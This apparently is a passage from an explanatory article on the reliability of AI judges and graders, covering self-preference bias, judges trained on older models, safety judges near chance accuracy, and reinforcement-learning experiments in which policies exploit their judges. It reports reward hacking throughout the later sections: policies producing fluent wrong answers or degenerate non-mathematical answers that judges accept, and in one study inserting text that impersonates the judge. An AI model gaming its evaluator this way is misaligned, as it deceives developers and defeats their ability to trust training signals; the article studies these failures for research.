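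Part of that pattern can be explained without bias. Experts rarely preferred the work of weak models, and agreement is easier when comparisons are lopsided, as on MT-Bench. The next table lists the win rates that the paper reports for four OpenAI models. The other two columns are calculated from those rates, ignoring ties, and are not measured agreement.

| Source model | Experts prefer the model's work | Agreement if the grader always picks the human's work | Agreement of two experts who pick at random at that rate |
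|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 87.5% | 78% |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 70.9% | 59% |
| o3 | 35.2% | 64.8% | 54% |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 61.0% | 52% |

A grader whose skill stayed constant would appear to get worse as models approached human quality. Close comparisons are also harder for both people and the grader. The gap between the grader's agreement with experts and the experts' agreement with each other, on the same model's work, is therefore more informative than the grader's agreement alone.

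That gap was smallest for models from companies other than OpenAI. This suggests that difficulty doesn't fully explain the gap, because one of those models, Claude Opus 4.1, was the strongest in the test. Experts rated its work at least as good as the human's in 47.6% of comparisons. If the gap arose only because outputs were close to human quality, it should have been at least as large for Claude as for GPT-5.

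### Bias or shared blind spots

Something about OpenAI's outputs, then, probably makes them harder for a grader built on GPT-5 to judge. Self-preference is one possible reason, but the agreement figures can't confirm it, because 1 − |H − A| doesn't show which side the grader's errors favor. Suppose experts prefer the model's work in 40 of 100 comparisons without ties, and the grader agrees with them in 66. If all 34 disagreements favored the model, the grader would give it a win rate of 74%. If 17 went each way, the win rate would be 40%, the same as the experts'.

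Averaging A − H for each source model, instead of its absolute value, would tell the two cases apart. A clearly positive average for OpenAI's models but not for the others would be good evidence of favoritism.

Another possible explanation is that the grader misses the same flaws as the model it grades. GPT-5 lost to the human professionals mainly because of formatting errors, and over half of the PDFs it made contained black squares. Under its ordinary instructions, it checked its files visually in only 15% of cases. A grader based on the same model might overlook these flaws too, even without a bias toward GPT-5's work. Nobody seems to have tested this guess, but it predicts a loss of agreement similar to what such a bias would cause, and it needs a different remedy, such as making the grader look at every page.

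The models have improved since then, but the grader hasn't visibly changed. The poster for *GDPval* at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, still describes the grader as experimental and gives no new agreement figures. It reports that the best model now wins or ties about 74% of comparisons with human experts, whereas no model reached 50% in the original paper. The grader's published agreement was therefore measured when the human's work was usually better, which would have raised the agreement of a grader that tended to favor the human.

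### How common self-preference is

The evidence that OpenAI cites for self-preference comes from much older models. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarize news articles and then compare their own summaries with those written by the other models and by people. All three models tended to favor their own summaries.

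Even without human ratings, the experiment showed that something was wrong with the models' judgments. Suppose GPT-4 preferred its own summaries to GPT-3.5's 70% of the time, and GPT-3.5 preferred its own to GPT-4's 60% of the time. If the two judges had the same standard, these shares would add up to 100%. They add up to 130%, so the judges can't both be right. In the experiment, the total was more than 100% for every pair of models, though this doesn't show which model in a pair is more at fault.

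Panickssery and colleagues suspected that models favor their own text because they recognize it. GPT-4 could pick out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to get better or worse at this, self-preference rose and fell roughly in line with recognition. They also tried labeling the summaries with their source and then swapping the labels. On one of the two sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to favoring whichever summary carried their own name. On the other set there was no clear effect, and Llama 2 showed none on either. (Llama 2 also reversed 89% of its verdicts when the order of the summaries changed, so there was not much of a preference to explain.)

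Later work has cast doubt on how much of the measured self-preference is real. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that researchers have confused bias with the effects of question difficulty. They often look for self-preference in cases where a model got a question wrong and then, as the judge, chose its own answer over a correct one. But models tend to get hard questions wrong, and a model that can't answer a question is also likely to judge the answers poorly. If it guesses, it will choose its own wrong answer about half the time, and it might have chosen another model's wrong answer just as often.

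The researchers repeated the experiments of four well-known papers and attributed, on average, 89.6% of the measured self-preference to this sort of uncertainty. Half of the reported effects lost statistical significance, and 44% of the experiments should have shown no bias or a bias in the opposite direction. Some evidence of real self-preference remained. For GDPval, a grader's errors on its own model's work are weak evidence of self-preference unless they are compared with its errors on equally difficult work by other models.

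Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to hold quality constant across 20 more recent models. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored each model's answers to 100 general questions on a scale from 0 to 10, and the researchers treated two answers as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points. Each of the 20 models then judged pairs of equal answers in both orders. The measure of bias is

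(share of pairs in which the judge picks its own answer both times) − (share of other models' pairs in which it picks a given answer both times)

Of the 20 models, eight favored their own answers, nine favored other models' answers, and three showed no clear bias. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer both times in 74% of pairs, against a baseline of 43%, for a bias of +0.31. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 19% of pairs, against a baseline of 42%, for a bias of −0.23.

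Models that judged accurately could still be biased toward or against their own answers. Thirteen of the models picked the better of two clearly unequal answers at least 80% of the time. Of these, six favored their own answers and four favored other models' answers by more than 0.08, and only three were in between.

Subtracting the baseline, as Yang and colleagues define it, doesn't remove general preferences for style or length, although they say it does. The baseline includes each pair of answers twice, once with each answer as the one to be picked. A judge that consistently prefers the longer answer scores one pick out of two, and so does a judge that consistently prefers the shorter one. The baseline is thus half the rate at which the judge keeps its verdict when the order changes, whichever style or length it prefers. A judge that prefers long answers and writes long answers will appear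 to favor itself. Claude's negative score may mean only that it prefers a style it doesn't usually write in.

This distinction may not matter much for deciding whether a judge's scores are fair, since some models' outputs get an advantage either way. It matters more for finding a remedy, because hiding the names of the source models, for instance, can't remove a preference for long answers.

The standard of equal quality is also questionable. GPT-5 and Gemini agreed only moderately about which answers were better (a rank correlation of 0.66). On deliberately difficult cases, three human experts confirmed the division into equal and unequal pairs 79.8% of the time. The paper's results for individual tasks are also inconsistent with its overall results. One Qwen model has an overall bias of 0.12 but a bias of at least 0.34 on each of three task types that together make up 86% of the questions.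 The finding that judges lean in different directions seems more reliable than the bias figure for any single judge.

Yang and colleagues could not test GPT-5 itself because it helped set the standard, but their results show that a capable judge does not necessarily favor its own outputs. GDPval's lower agreement with experts on OpenAI models' outputs could reflect a bias for or against those outputs, since a judge that was too harsh on its own model's outputs would also agree less with experts about them.

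### Judges fine-tuned on older models

GDPval's grader was trained to grade, as many judges now are, and such a judge may depend heavily on the outputs it was trained on. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether judges trained on older models' outputs can still grade those of newer models. Its labels come from answer keys instead of human raters, so the experiment measures whether a judge can still recognize a correct answer and doesn't cover matters of taste.

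The researchers divided nine open models into two groups. The weak models, which were older or smaller, solved 17% to 26% of DeepScaleR, a set of difficult math problems. The strong models solved 42% to 50%. For each problem, they paired a correct and an incorrect answer from the same model so that a judge could not rely on differences in style between models. The weak and strong test sets used the same problems.

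Three models served as judges, and each learned from either weak or strong outputs. The three training methods were imitating good verdicts by GPT-4o, learning from pairs of good and bad verdicts, and combining the two. A judge got credit only if it picked the correct answer in both orders of presentation, so guessing would score 25%.

The paper defines two main measures:

FutureProof = (accuracy on strong outputs) − (accuracy on weak outputs), for a judge that learned from weak outputs

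RefreshAdvantage = (accuracy of a judge that learned from strong outputs) − (accuracy of a judge that learned from weak outputs), both on strong outputs

The first measures what happens when a developer keeps an old judge for new models, and the second how much a retrained judge would help. Here are the accuracies on new problems under the combined training method, which usually worked best:

| Judge | Learned from | Accuracy on weak outputs | Accuracy on strong outputs |
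|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | No fine-tuning | 30.8% | 27.8% |
| | Weak outputs | 58.5% | 55.3% |
| | Strong outputs | 57.6% | 59.3% |
| Ministral 8B | No fine-tuning | 33.8% | 29.1% |
| | Weak outputs | 56.7% | 53.3% |
| | Strong outputs | 58.8% | 60.9% |
| Mistral 24B | No fine-tuning | 40.8% | 38.0% |
| | Weak outputs | 71.4% | 65.2% |
| | Strong outputs | 68.5% | 71.1% |

FutureProof was negative for all nine combinations of judge and training method, ranging from −0.9 to −6.2 points with an average of −3.6. Singh and colleagues conclude that judges generalize poorly to newer models. But before any fine-tuning, the same three judges also did worse on strong outputs, by 2.7 to 4.7 points (3.5 on average). Since they had not yet learned from weak outputs, most of the drop after fine-tuning could be because a strong model's mistakes are harder to spot.

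RefreshAdvantage is better evidence because both judges grade the same outputs, so the difficulty cancels out. It was positive in all nine cases, ranging from 0.3 to 7.6 points and averaging 4.1. So the outputs a judge learns from affect which models it can grade well. The smallest gains came from imitation alone.

Judges generalized better from strong outputs to weak ones than from weak to strong. Judges trained on strong outputs did almost as well on weak outputs as judges trained on weak ones, with differences ranging from −3.3 to +2.1 points and averaging −1.1. Switching from weak to strong training outputs therefore raised performance by about four points on the new models and lowered it by about one point on the old ones, which is worthwhile for most developers.

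On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions that depends more on knowledge, the effects had the same signs but were smaller. FutureProof ranged from −0.1 to −1.8 points, and RefreshAdvantage from 1.3 to 4.4.

New questions could affect a judge's accuracy more than new source models do. The best judge in the table, Mistral 24B trained on strong outputs, scored 81.3% on new answers to math problems from its training set and 71.1% on new problems. Validation that reuses the judge's training questions could therefore overstate its accuracy by more than the effect of any change of source model in the experiment.

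Singh and colleagues also tried continual training, in which a judge trained on weak outputs gets some further training on strong ones. This requires less training than starting again, and they report that it makes judges adapt better, but the accuracy gains in their table are small. On strong outputs, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 33.9% to 37.2% and Mistral 24B from 65.4% to 66.1%, while Ministral 8B barely changed (54.8% to 54.9%). All three remained about four points behind judges trained on strong outputs from the start.

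FutureProof improved for all three, but for Ministral and Mistral this was mostly because they got worse at grading weak outputs. A measure based on the difference between two accuracies can improve when the higher one falls. Developers who track a judge across model generations should therefore look at both accuracies as well as the gap.

### Safety judges

Safety judges decide whether a response is harmful, and researchers use them to measure how well a model's safeguards work. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) argues that validating a judge on ordinary outputs provides little evidence of how reliable it is for this use. For the paper, humans labeled 6,642 responses to harmful requests, some of them worded to get around safeguards. The responses came from four open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters.

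The researchers then tested four safety judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses for each combination of model and method of asking. Their average accuracy was only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing, and it varied with the source model. On responses to plainly worded requests, one judge was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of the time for Gemma 3 27B.

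That difference is weaker evidence than it looks, because each combination had about 140 responses on average, making 13 points only about two standard errors, and the paper's example was chosen from many possible ones. Averaged over judges and methods, responses from smaller models were slightly harder to judge. Singh and colleagues found the reverse for math, where stronger models' responses were harder. A small model's response to a harmful request may be garbled or only half compliant, and so hard to classify, whereas a strong model's wrong proof may look just like a right one.

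The near-chance accuracy comes from a test set that leaves out nearly all the easy cases, so it doesn't show that safety judges perform near chance on ordinary outputs. Humans labeled only responses that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful, because labeling thousands of obvious refusals would have wasted most of the budget.

But this makes the result more relevant to optimization. Searching for harmful responses and keeping those a judge flags means selecting on that judge's score. By the paper's counts, humans considered 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged responses harmful, or 22%. (The paper swaps the two percentages, but its description of the ratings fits the counts.) As in the reweighting example, selection kept the false alarms that the judge couldn't catch, and the other judges had great trouble telling them from the responses that were actually harmful.

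The judges' mistakes overlapped. On responses that the other three judges all got wrong, a judge's accuracy fell as low as 17%, far below chance. For some kinds of request, the judges were almost unanimous but wrong.

Heavier selection also produced more misleading scores. One of the methods tested draws a very large number of responses to each request and counts as successful if the judge flags any of them. In the paper's main example, this method had the highest success rate according to the judge, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each method's rate by the share of its flagged responses that were truly harmful. The experiment involved no model training, but sampling until the judge flags a response is a form of best-of-n.

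### New models and optimized models

Apart from such cases of selection, comparing source models can show that agreement depends on both the judge and the source model, and that a figure from one set of models may be several points off for another. Agreement doesn't always fall on new models. In *Trust or Escalate*, a judge that abstains when its confidence is low kept its guaranteed level of agreement with humans on source models it had not been calibrated on.

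These comparisons can't show what optimization does. A new model's mistakes differ from an old model's for many reasons, such as its size, its training data and the difficulty of the tasks it can attempt. A given judge will miss some of those mistakes, but the model hasn't been trained on that judge's score, which would make the missed mistakes more common. A judge could therefore do well on ten new source models in a row and still have a flaw that would ruin a training run, if none of the ten had been trained on its score.

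An effect of optimization can also be mistaken for self-preference. Developers of commercial models increasingly train on judges' scores and seldom disclose which judges they used. If OpenAI trained GPT-5 partly on the scores of a related model, optimization could explain the grader's lower agreement with humans on GPT-5's outputs. Comparing finished models cannot distinguish this from self-preference.

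GDPval includes one deliberate step toward optimization. Patwardhan and colleagues gave GPT-5 better instructions for checking its files, let it fetch material from the web, and had a GPT-5 judge choose the best of four attempts. Human experts then preferred its work about 5 percentage points more often. Light selection by a closely related judge evidently didn't cancel out the improvement, but the researchers made all three changes together, so most of the gain may have come from the instructions.

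To isolate the effect of optimization, an experiment has to compare the same model before and after training on a judge's score. Both versions have to answer the same questions and be measured against a standard of quality that doesn't depend on the judge. The easiest standard to use is an answer key.

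## Training experiments with checkable answers

Mathematics is useful for studying judges because an answer key shows whether each output is correct. Researchers can train a policy on a judge's score, hide the key from both models, and count the judge's errors at any point in training. They can also train a second copy of the policy the same way but reward it for matching the key. If something goes wrong only in the first run, the judge is probably the cause.

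The answer key is an imperfect substitute for human raters. It usually covers only the final number, so a right answer from bad reasoning counts as good. A person reading quickly might also accept the same wrong solution as the judge, and the two would then agree. These experiments therefore test whether a judge still agrees with a rater who knows the answer, which is a stricter standard than agreement with an ordinary rater.

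### Fluent wrong answers

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, used reinforcement learning to train two policies on the grade-school math word problems in GSM8K. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, which solved 33% and 61% of held-out problems before this training. Eight judges with 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters supplied the rewards. The 42 training runs covered 12 combinations of policy and judge.

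Each judge received a problem and a proposed solution, but no reference answer, and assessed whether the final answer was correct. The reward increased with the probability the judge assigned to "Yes". Training used GRPO for 150 to 250 steps, with no KL penalty.

To count errors, Wang set a threshold for each pair before training, at the score where the judge accepted 80% of correct answers, and then left it alone. Wrong answers that score above it count as false positives. Here are seven of the 12 pairs:

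| Policy | Judge | False-positive rate before training | False-positive rate, steps 101–150 | Held-out answers accepted, start → step 150 | Held-out accuracy, start → step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | OLMo-2 1B | 0.430 | 0.99 | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.449 | 0.99 | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | 0.265 | 0.86 | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| 0.5B | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.282 | 0.76 | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% |
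| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.161 | 0.47 | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | 0.359 | 0.78 | 69% → 90% | 61% → 59% |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.218 | 0.54 | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |

The last two columns give the maximum possible agreement between each judge and the answer key. At step 150, the 3B judge accepted 91% of the smaller policy's held-out answers, but only 25% of all its held-out answers were correct, so the judge and the key disagreed on at least 66% and agreed on at most 34%. For the same policy, the maximum is 75% with the 7B judge and 2% with the OLMo judge.

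Youden's J also fell. For the 3B judge and the smaller policy, it was 0.80 − 0.265 = 0.535 before training. Late in training, it could not have been above 0.14, even if the judge had come to accept every correct answer.

Wang measured the Qwen2.5 judges' false-positive rate on 324 problems that both policies had got wrong in every sample before training. The rate rose about as much on these as on all problems, so the policies had changed how they got the same problems wrong. This counts against the explanation that the wrong answers left late in training came from different problems, where errors are harder to spot.

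#### What happened to accuracy

No pair's average held-out accuracy rose by more than 4 percentage points at any evaluation, and under the weaker judges it fell sharply. But a developer watching the training run might have thought it was going well, because the share of correct answers among the samples drawn for training rose in 11 of the 12 pairs. For the smaller policy under the 7B judge, it rose from 23% to 47%.

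Most of that rise probably came from the policies more consistently giving the answers they were already most likely to give, rather than from new ability. During training, the policy's words are sampled partly at random, whereas the held-out test takes the most likely word each time, and the random samples had started out much less accurate. When Wang tested four pairs at step 50 on the same held-out problems, accuracy with random sampling had risen by 12 to 23 points, while accuracy with the most likely words showed no detectable change.

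The control runs used the same recipe but rewarded correct answers. They raised the larger policy's held-out accuracy by 5.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so the recipe could improve this policy, but the judges' rewards did not. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points, with an interval that includes zero, so the recipe may explain why its accuracy stayed flat under the 7B judge. The recipe does not explain the collapses, because the smaller policy still solved 32% of the held-out problems after 150 steps of rewards for correct answers, compared with 9% under the 1.5B judge.

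#### What the judges accepted

At step 57, the 7B judge accepted the larger policy's incorrect solution to a problem about three children drawing pictures. Randy drew 5, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The policy correctly worked out 8 for Peter and 28 for Quincy, but then wrote 5 + 8 + 28 = 31. The sum is 41. Every earlier step is right, and the solution looks just like a correct one.

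This is fairly typical. In a sample of 220 accepted answers that were wrong according to the answer key, 127 had errors in the setup, 54 had errors in the arithmetic and 28 came from misreading the problem. Wang found no strange strings aimed at the judge, and the accepted wrong answers were generally no longer than the rejected ones. Before training, the policy already wrote short, fluent, wrong solutions, and the judges accepted some of them. As in the reweighting example, training made an existing kind of bad output more common.

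In a check of 300 accepted answers that the grading program had marked wrong, 17 were actually correct. The program had typically taken the wrong number as the final answer, such as the "2" in "240 oysters in 2 hours". Twelve of the 17 came from the larger policy under the 7B judge, so the late false-positive rate of 0.54 for that pair is somewhat too high.

### An earlier result and its ceiling

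Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had already found this pattern on GSM8K with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that judged its own answers. Zhou trained the model to prefer answers it had accepted over answers it had rejected. After two rounds, it accepted 94% of its answers, up from 72%, while accuracy stayed near 20%. The false-positive rate rose from 0.65 to 0.91. When Zhou used the answer key to choose the preferred answers instead, the gap between acceptance and accuracy barely changed.

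Accuracy was only 20% because the policy had to answer without reasoning first. This matters for how alarming the numbers are. A judge can't accept more than 100% of answers, so the gap between its acceptance rate and the true accuracy is at most

1 − accuracy.

At 20% accuracy, the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and true accuracy could reach 80 points, and it reached 74. When Zhou let the policy reason, it started at 84% accuracy, and the gap was only 9 points after training. Weak policies therefore produce larger gaps. But the judge still accepted 54% of the stronger policy's remaining wrong answers, so a developer who gave that policy harder problems could expect the gap to widen again.

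Zhou also found a remedy that nearly eliminated the judge's false positives on these problems. Telling the judge to recompute the answer left its false-positive rate at 0.72, but making it write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's lowered the rate to 0.01. The judge could solve 93% of the problems on its own, but seeing a finished solution seems to have biased it toward accepting that answer.

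A judge that can solve nearly every problem almost has an answer key. On programming tasks, the method helped larger judges but made a 1.7-billion-parameter judge slightly worse, because most of that judge's own solutions were wrong.

The two studies differ on how well wrong answers optimized against one judge fool another. In Zhou's experiment, a Gemma judge that played no part in training accepted 76% of the policy's wrong answers before training and 92% after. A Llama judge's acceptance rate rose less, from 48% to 57%. Wang had a 3B Llama model grade wrong answers that had fooled the Qwen judges. Answers optimized against the 1.5B Qwen judge fooled the Llama model barely more than ordinary wrong answers did, while answers optimized against the 3B and 7B judges partly fooled it. A second judge from another family would therefore catch only some of the wrong answers that fool the first.

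### Judge quality or the gap between judge and policy

A better judge should be harder to exploit, but how fast and how far a policy exploits it may depend on the judge's own quality or on how the judge compares with the policy. The difference matters to a developer who keeps the same judge while the policies improve. If only the judge's own quality matters, each new policy should exploit it about as much as the last one did, but if the gap between judge and policy matters, exploitation will get worse with every generation.

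#### Evidence for judge quality

Wang measured a judge's quality by its AUC before training, which is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the judges ranged from 0.68 to 0.89. The depth of hacking is the share of the remaining room for error that training used up:

(late false-positive rate − initial rate) / (1 − initial rate)

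For the smaller policy, this comes to (0.86 − 0.265) / (1 − 0.265) = 0.81 under the 3B judge and 0.37 under the 7B judge.

Over the 12 pairs, the rank correlation between judge quality and depth was −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). In each of the three model families with judges of different sizes, the larger judge was exploited less deeply, though in one family the interval touched zero. Size doesn't fully explain depth, since judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters from three families ended at depths of 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85.

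The correlation also supports only limited conclusions, because all these judges were general-purpose models that answered with a single word and no reasoning, and each pair had only two to four runs.

#### Evidence for the gap

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, argue that hacking gets worse precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy. Their experiment at Google DeepMind used much larger models than Wang's. The policy was comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The problems were similar to those in a hard American high-school competition. The judge reasoned at length before each verdict and voted eight times on every solution.

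Here, training on the judge's score helped at first. Accuracy on held-out problems rose from a little below 67% to a peak of 72.6%, compared with 77.3% for a policy rewarded using the true answers. Accuracy then declined while the reward kept rising, much as in the curves of Gao and colleagues. The policy learned to insert text that impersonated the judge, or the opponent mentioned in its instructions, and by 60% of the way through training it did so in almost every answer. So neither a larger model nor a judge that reasons prevents this kind of failure, at least when the judge is weaker than the policy.

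The researchers then weakened the judge further by turning off its reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. The policy exploited the weakened judge faster. This result fits the gap view and the other view equally well, because weakening a judge both lowers its quality and puts it further behind the policy.

#### Why Wang's experiment couldn't settle it

To separate the two, an experiment needs pairs in which the better judge has the smaller lead over its policy. Wang defined the judge's lead as

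logit(judge's AUC) − logit(policy's accuracy), where logit(x) = log(x / (1 − x)).

The 3B judge's lead over the smaller policy is 1.69 − (−0.71) = 2.40. The 7B judge is better, but so is the larger policy it was paired with, so its lead is only about 1.5. The 3B judge nevertheless reached a depth of 0.5 after about 26 steps, compared with about 90 for the 7B judge. If a judge's lead were what protected it, the 3B judge should have taken at least as long. A second such comparison gave the same result, and both comparisons were chosen before the runs.

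This is decent evidence that the lead alone doesn't set the pace. It doesn't show that judge quality does, for reasons that are mostly built into the design:

- With a single policy, the second term in the formula is a constant, so ranking judges by their lead and ranking them by their AUC give the same order. With two policies, the two measures differ only by one fixed shift between the policies. Twelve pairs that share judges and policies can't do much with that. The correlation with depth was −0.69 for AUC and −0.30 for the lead, but the interval for the difference just reaches zero. For the speed of hacking, neither measure had a correlation clearly different from zero.
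- The gap view is mainly about judges that are weaker than the policy, and Wang had almost none. The one judge smaller than its policy, with 0.6 billion parameters against 1.5 billion, solved about as many problems as the policy did (58.5% against 61%). It also came from a different model family than the judge that served as its comparison, which had itself reached a depth of 0.965. There was hardly any room left to do worse.

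Evidence from other tasks doesn't resolve this either. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found that creative writing results kept improving as the judge grew, even once it was larger than the policy, but both views would predict this. A cleaner test would hold one judge fixed and train increasingly strong policies against it, including several that are clearly better than the judge at the task.

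### Which flaw a policy finds first

Any single measure of quality averages over a judge's flaws, but a policy can gain reward by exploiting just one. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) provides an example. Its judges had an easier task than Wang's because they were given the reference answer and only had to decide whether the policy's answer matched it. Fine-tuning a 1.5-billion-parameter model for this task raised the share of correct answers it recognized from 49% to 62%, measured on answers that a rule-based checker had failed to match. The model was also right more often when it accepted an answer.

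They then trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with each version of the judge helping to set the reward. After about 450 iterations against the improved judge, the reward rose sharply while the true accuracy fell. The policy had started producing degenerate answers that contained no mathematics, and the judge marked them as correct. Training with the original judge did not run into this problem, even though that judge also accepted degenerate answers at high rates when the researchers tested it with some.

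Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, offer a simple explanation. Training can reinforce a flaw only if the policy actually produces it and the judge then accepts it. They call the expected number of such events per training step the flaw's exposure:

exposure = answers per step × share of the policy's answers with the flaw × share of those that the judge accepts

In one run, the policy wrote 256 answers per step. One kind of degenerate answer made up 2.13% of its output, and the judge accepted 61% of those. Another kind made up 0.59%, and the judge accepted 90% of those.

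- First kind: 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 ≈ 3.33 rewarded answers per step
- Second kind: 256 × 0.0059 × 0.90 ≈ 1.35 rewarded answers per step

The policy exploited the first kind, which is the greater danger when measured by exposure. Testing the judge alone would make the second kind look more dangerous. The researchers had predicted from earlier runs that the exploitation would begin around step 82, with a 90% range of 44 to 153, and it began at step 60.

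#### The 36 runs

The main experiment covered 14 kinds of degenerate answer, seven judges and a policy with 1.5 billion parameters. The policy almost never wrote such answers on its own (only 19 of 174,760 samples contained one), so Lyu and colleagues planted them. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the policy on its own correct answers, replacing 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples with each kind of degenerate answer. They rotated these percentages so that every kind was planted at every percentage in some run. Three of the 36 runs were controls with none planted.

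The policy learned to exploit a flaw in 12 runs. In all 12, the flaw it exploited first had the highest exposure. That flaw had the highest false-positive rate in only 6 runs and was the one the policy produced most often in only 2. In 5 runs, it had the highest product of these two factors without being highest on either.

For the cruder question of whether a policy would exploit a given flaw at all, the false-positive rate alone did almost as well as exposure. In the core set of 24 runs, exposure ranked an exploited flaw above an unexploited one 97.4% of the time, compared with 93.7% for the false-positive rate. The judge's ordinary accuracy did so only 38% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing.

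Exposure also explains why the more accurate of two related judges was exploited more often. Lyu and colleagues used the same starting policies with both judges. On hard problems, the policy exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in only one. Their balanced accuracies (the average of accuracy on correct and on wrong answers) were 0.979 and 0.933. But the more accurate judge accepted two of the degenerate answers on 63% and 61% of problems, while the other accepted them on 13% and 37%, a difference that an accuracy test on ordinary answers does not detect.

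#### Why only hard problems

The policy exploited the judges only on hard problems, which it had solved once or twice in eight attempts before training. But the judges accepted degenerate answers just as often on easy problems, which the policy had solved five to seven times.

The reason probably lies in how GRPO compares the answers in a group. If the judge accepts a share q of a group of eight, each accepted answer gets a push of

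√(7(1 − q) / (8q)).

The push toward a degenerate answer is 2.5 when it is the only one of eight that the judge accepts, and 0.7 when the judge also accepts four honest answers. A flaw also becomes more common only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's average answer. On hard problems, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of all answers early in training, so a flaw with a 61% acceptance rate was well above average. On easy problems they accepted 61% to 67% of answers, so the same flaw would have been average at best.

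This is a bit worrying, because developers prefer to train on problems that the policy can't yet solve reliably. (The two sets of problems also came from different sources in different proportions, so difficulty may not be the only cause.)

#### How far the prediction reaches

Exposure predicts which flaw the policy exploits first, but not which one it ends up exploiting. In several runs, a flaw with a higher false-positive rate later replaced the first one, once the first had filled most of each group and no longer stood out. When the researchers blocked the dominant flaw by rule in two runs, the policy started exploiting a different one only 10 and 20 steps later than it had started exploiting the original.

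The study's main weakness is the planting. Planted answers made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples in the main runs, which no developer would do on purpose. Six more runs, with two flaws planted in 3% to 3.8% of examples, gave the same result, and exposure identified the winning flaw each time. But in the three runs without planting, the policy exploited nothing in 300 steps. The experiment therefore shows which flaw wins when the policy already produces some flawed answers, but gives little evidence of how often this would happen naturally.

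Such an audit also covers only flaws that somebody has thought to list. Newer judges don't necessarily have fewer of these flaws. A 35-billion-parameter Qwen judge from 2026 accepted the same degenerate answer on 85% of problems, while another judge from that year accepted no single degenerate answer on more than 1.5% of problems.

The fluent wrong answers in Wang's experiment are not on any such list, and they arose without anyone planting them. With 64 answers per step, about 76% of them wrong, and a judge that accepts 26.5% of wrong answers, the smaller policy would have received about 13 rewards for wrong answers in the first step. Lyu and colleagues saw no exploitation in their main runs when a flaw's exposure was below 1.92. The comparison is loose because fluent errors are many flaws rather than one, but the difference may explain why the 3B judge lasted only a couple of dozen steps.

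### Which errors spread to new questions

A judge's mistake during training does limited harm if the policy learns only to repeat that one answer. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) studied what carries over, using short factual questions instead of mathematics. In 814 runs, they trained 7-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models to answer or say "I don't know". Models earned 1 point for an accepted answer, half a point for "I don't know", and 0 for a rejected answer.

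They first built an artificial grader that accepted an arbitrary but fixed 35% of wrong answers, so its mistakes had no pattern. After the policy trained against it, the grader accepted 83% to 85% of the policy's wrong answers to the training questions, but only 35% to 36% of those to new questions, as expected by chance. The policy had memorized which wrong answers the grader accepted for individual training questions.

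Mistakes with a pattern had a different effect. In all eight runs, training with a grader that favored long answers led the policy to give long answers to new questions. Kenton and colleagues found something similar in mathematics, where the ability to fool the judge carried over to new problems more easily than the ability to solve them. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses vary little between problems, while mathematical skills are more specific. So two judges with equal false-positive rates could do very different damage, depending on whether a policy can recognize when the judge will err.

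Wrongly rejecting good answers can also do lasting damage. A judge that accepts most answers teaches the policy never to say "I don't know", so Yue and Vance also tried strict judges that accepted only 35% of the untrained policy's answers. One of these tended to reject correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire. The 750 training questions included twelve such capitals that the policy got right, and the judge rejected eleven of them. Yue and Vance then tested the trained policy on other former states whose capitals it had named correctly before training. It said "I don't know" to 98% of these questions, but still answered questions about present-day capitals.

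To confirm the cause, the researchers copied another judge's rejections and changed only the verdicts on those twelve answers. The policy refused 31% of the former capitals it knew when all twelve were accepted, 85% when four were rejected, and 97% when all twelve were rejected.

When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", the policy gave the right capital for 94% of the questions it had been refusing, so it had not lost the knowledge. The usual statistics did not reveal the problem either. Policies trained by the strict judges refused 25.5 known answers per 100 new questions, close to the 26.6 refused by policies that lost rewards at random and abstained equally often. Only a breakdown by type of question showed that answers in one category had almost disappeared.

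## Training experiments on open-ended tasks

Most tasks that developers need a judge for have no answer key, so researchers usually check the training judge against a stronger reference judge, which grades the same outputs without influencing training. If the training judge's score keeps rising while the reference judge's score levels off or falls, they conclude that the policy is exploiting the training judge.

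Suppose each judge passes or fails every output. Outputs that both judges pass add equally to both scores, so the gap between the scores is

gap = (share of outputs that only the training judge passes) − (share that only the reference judge passes)

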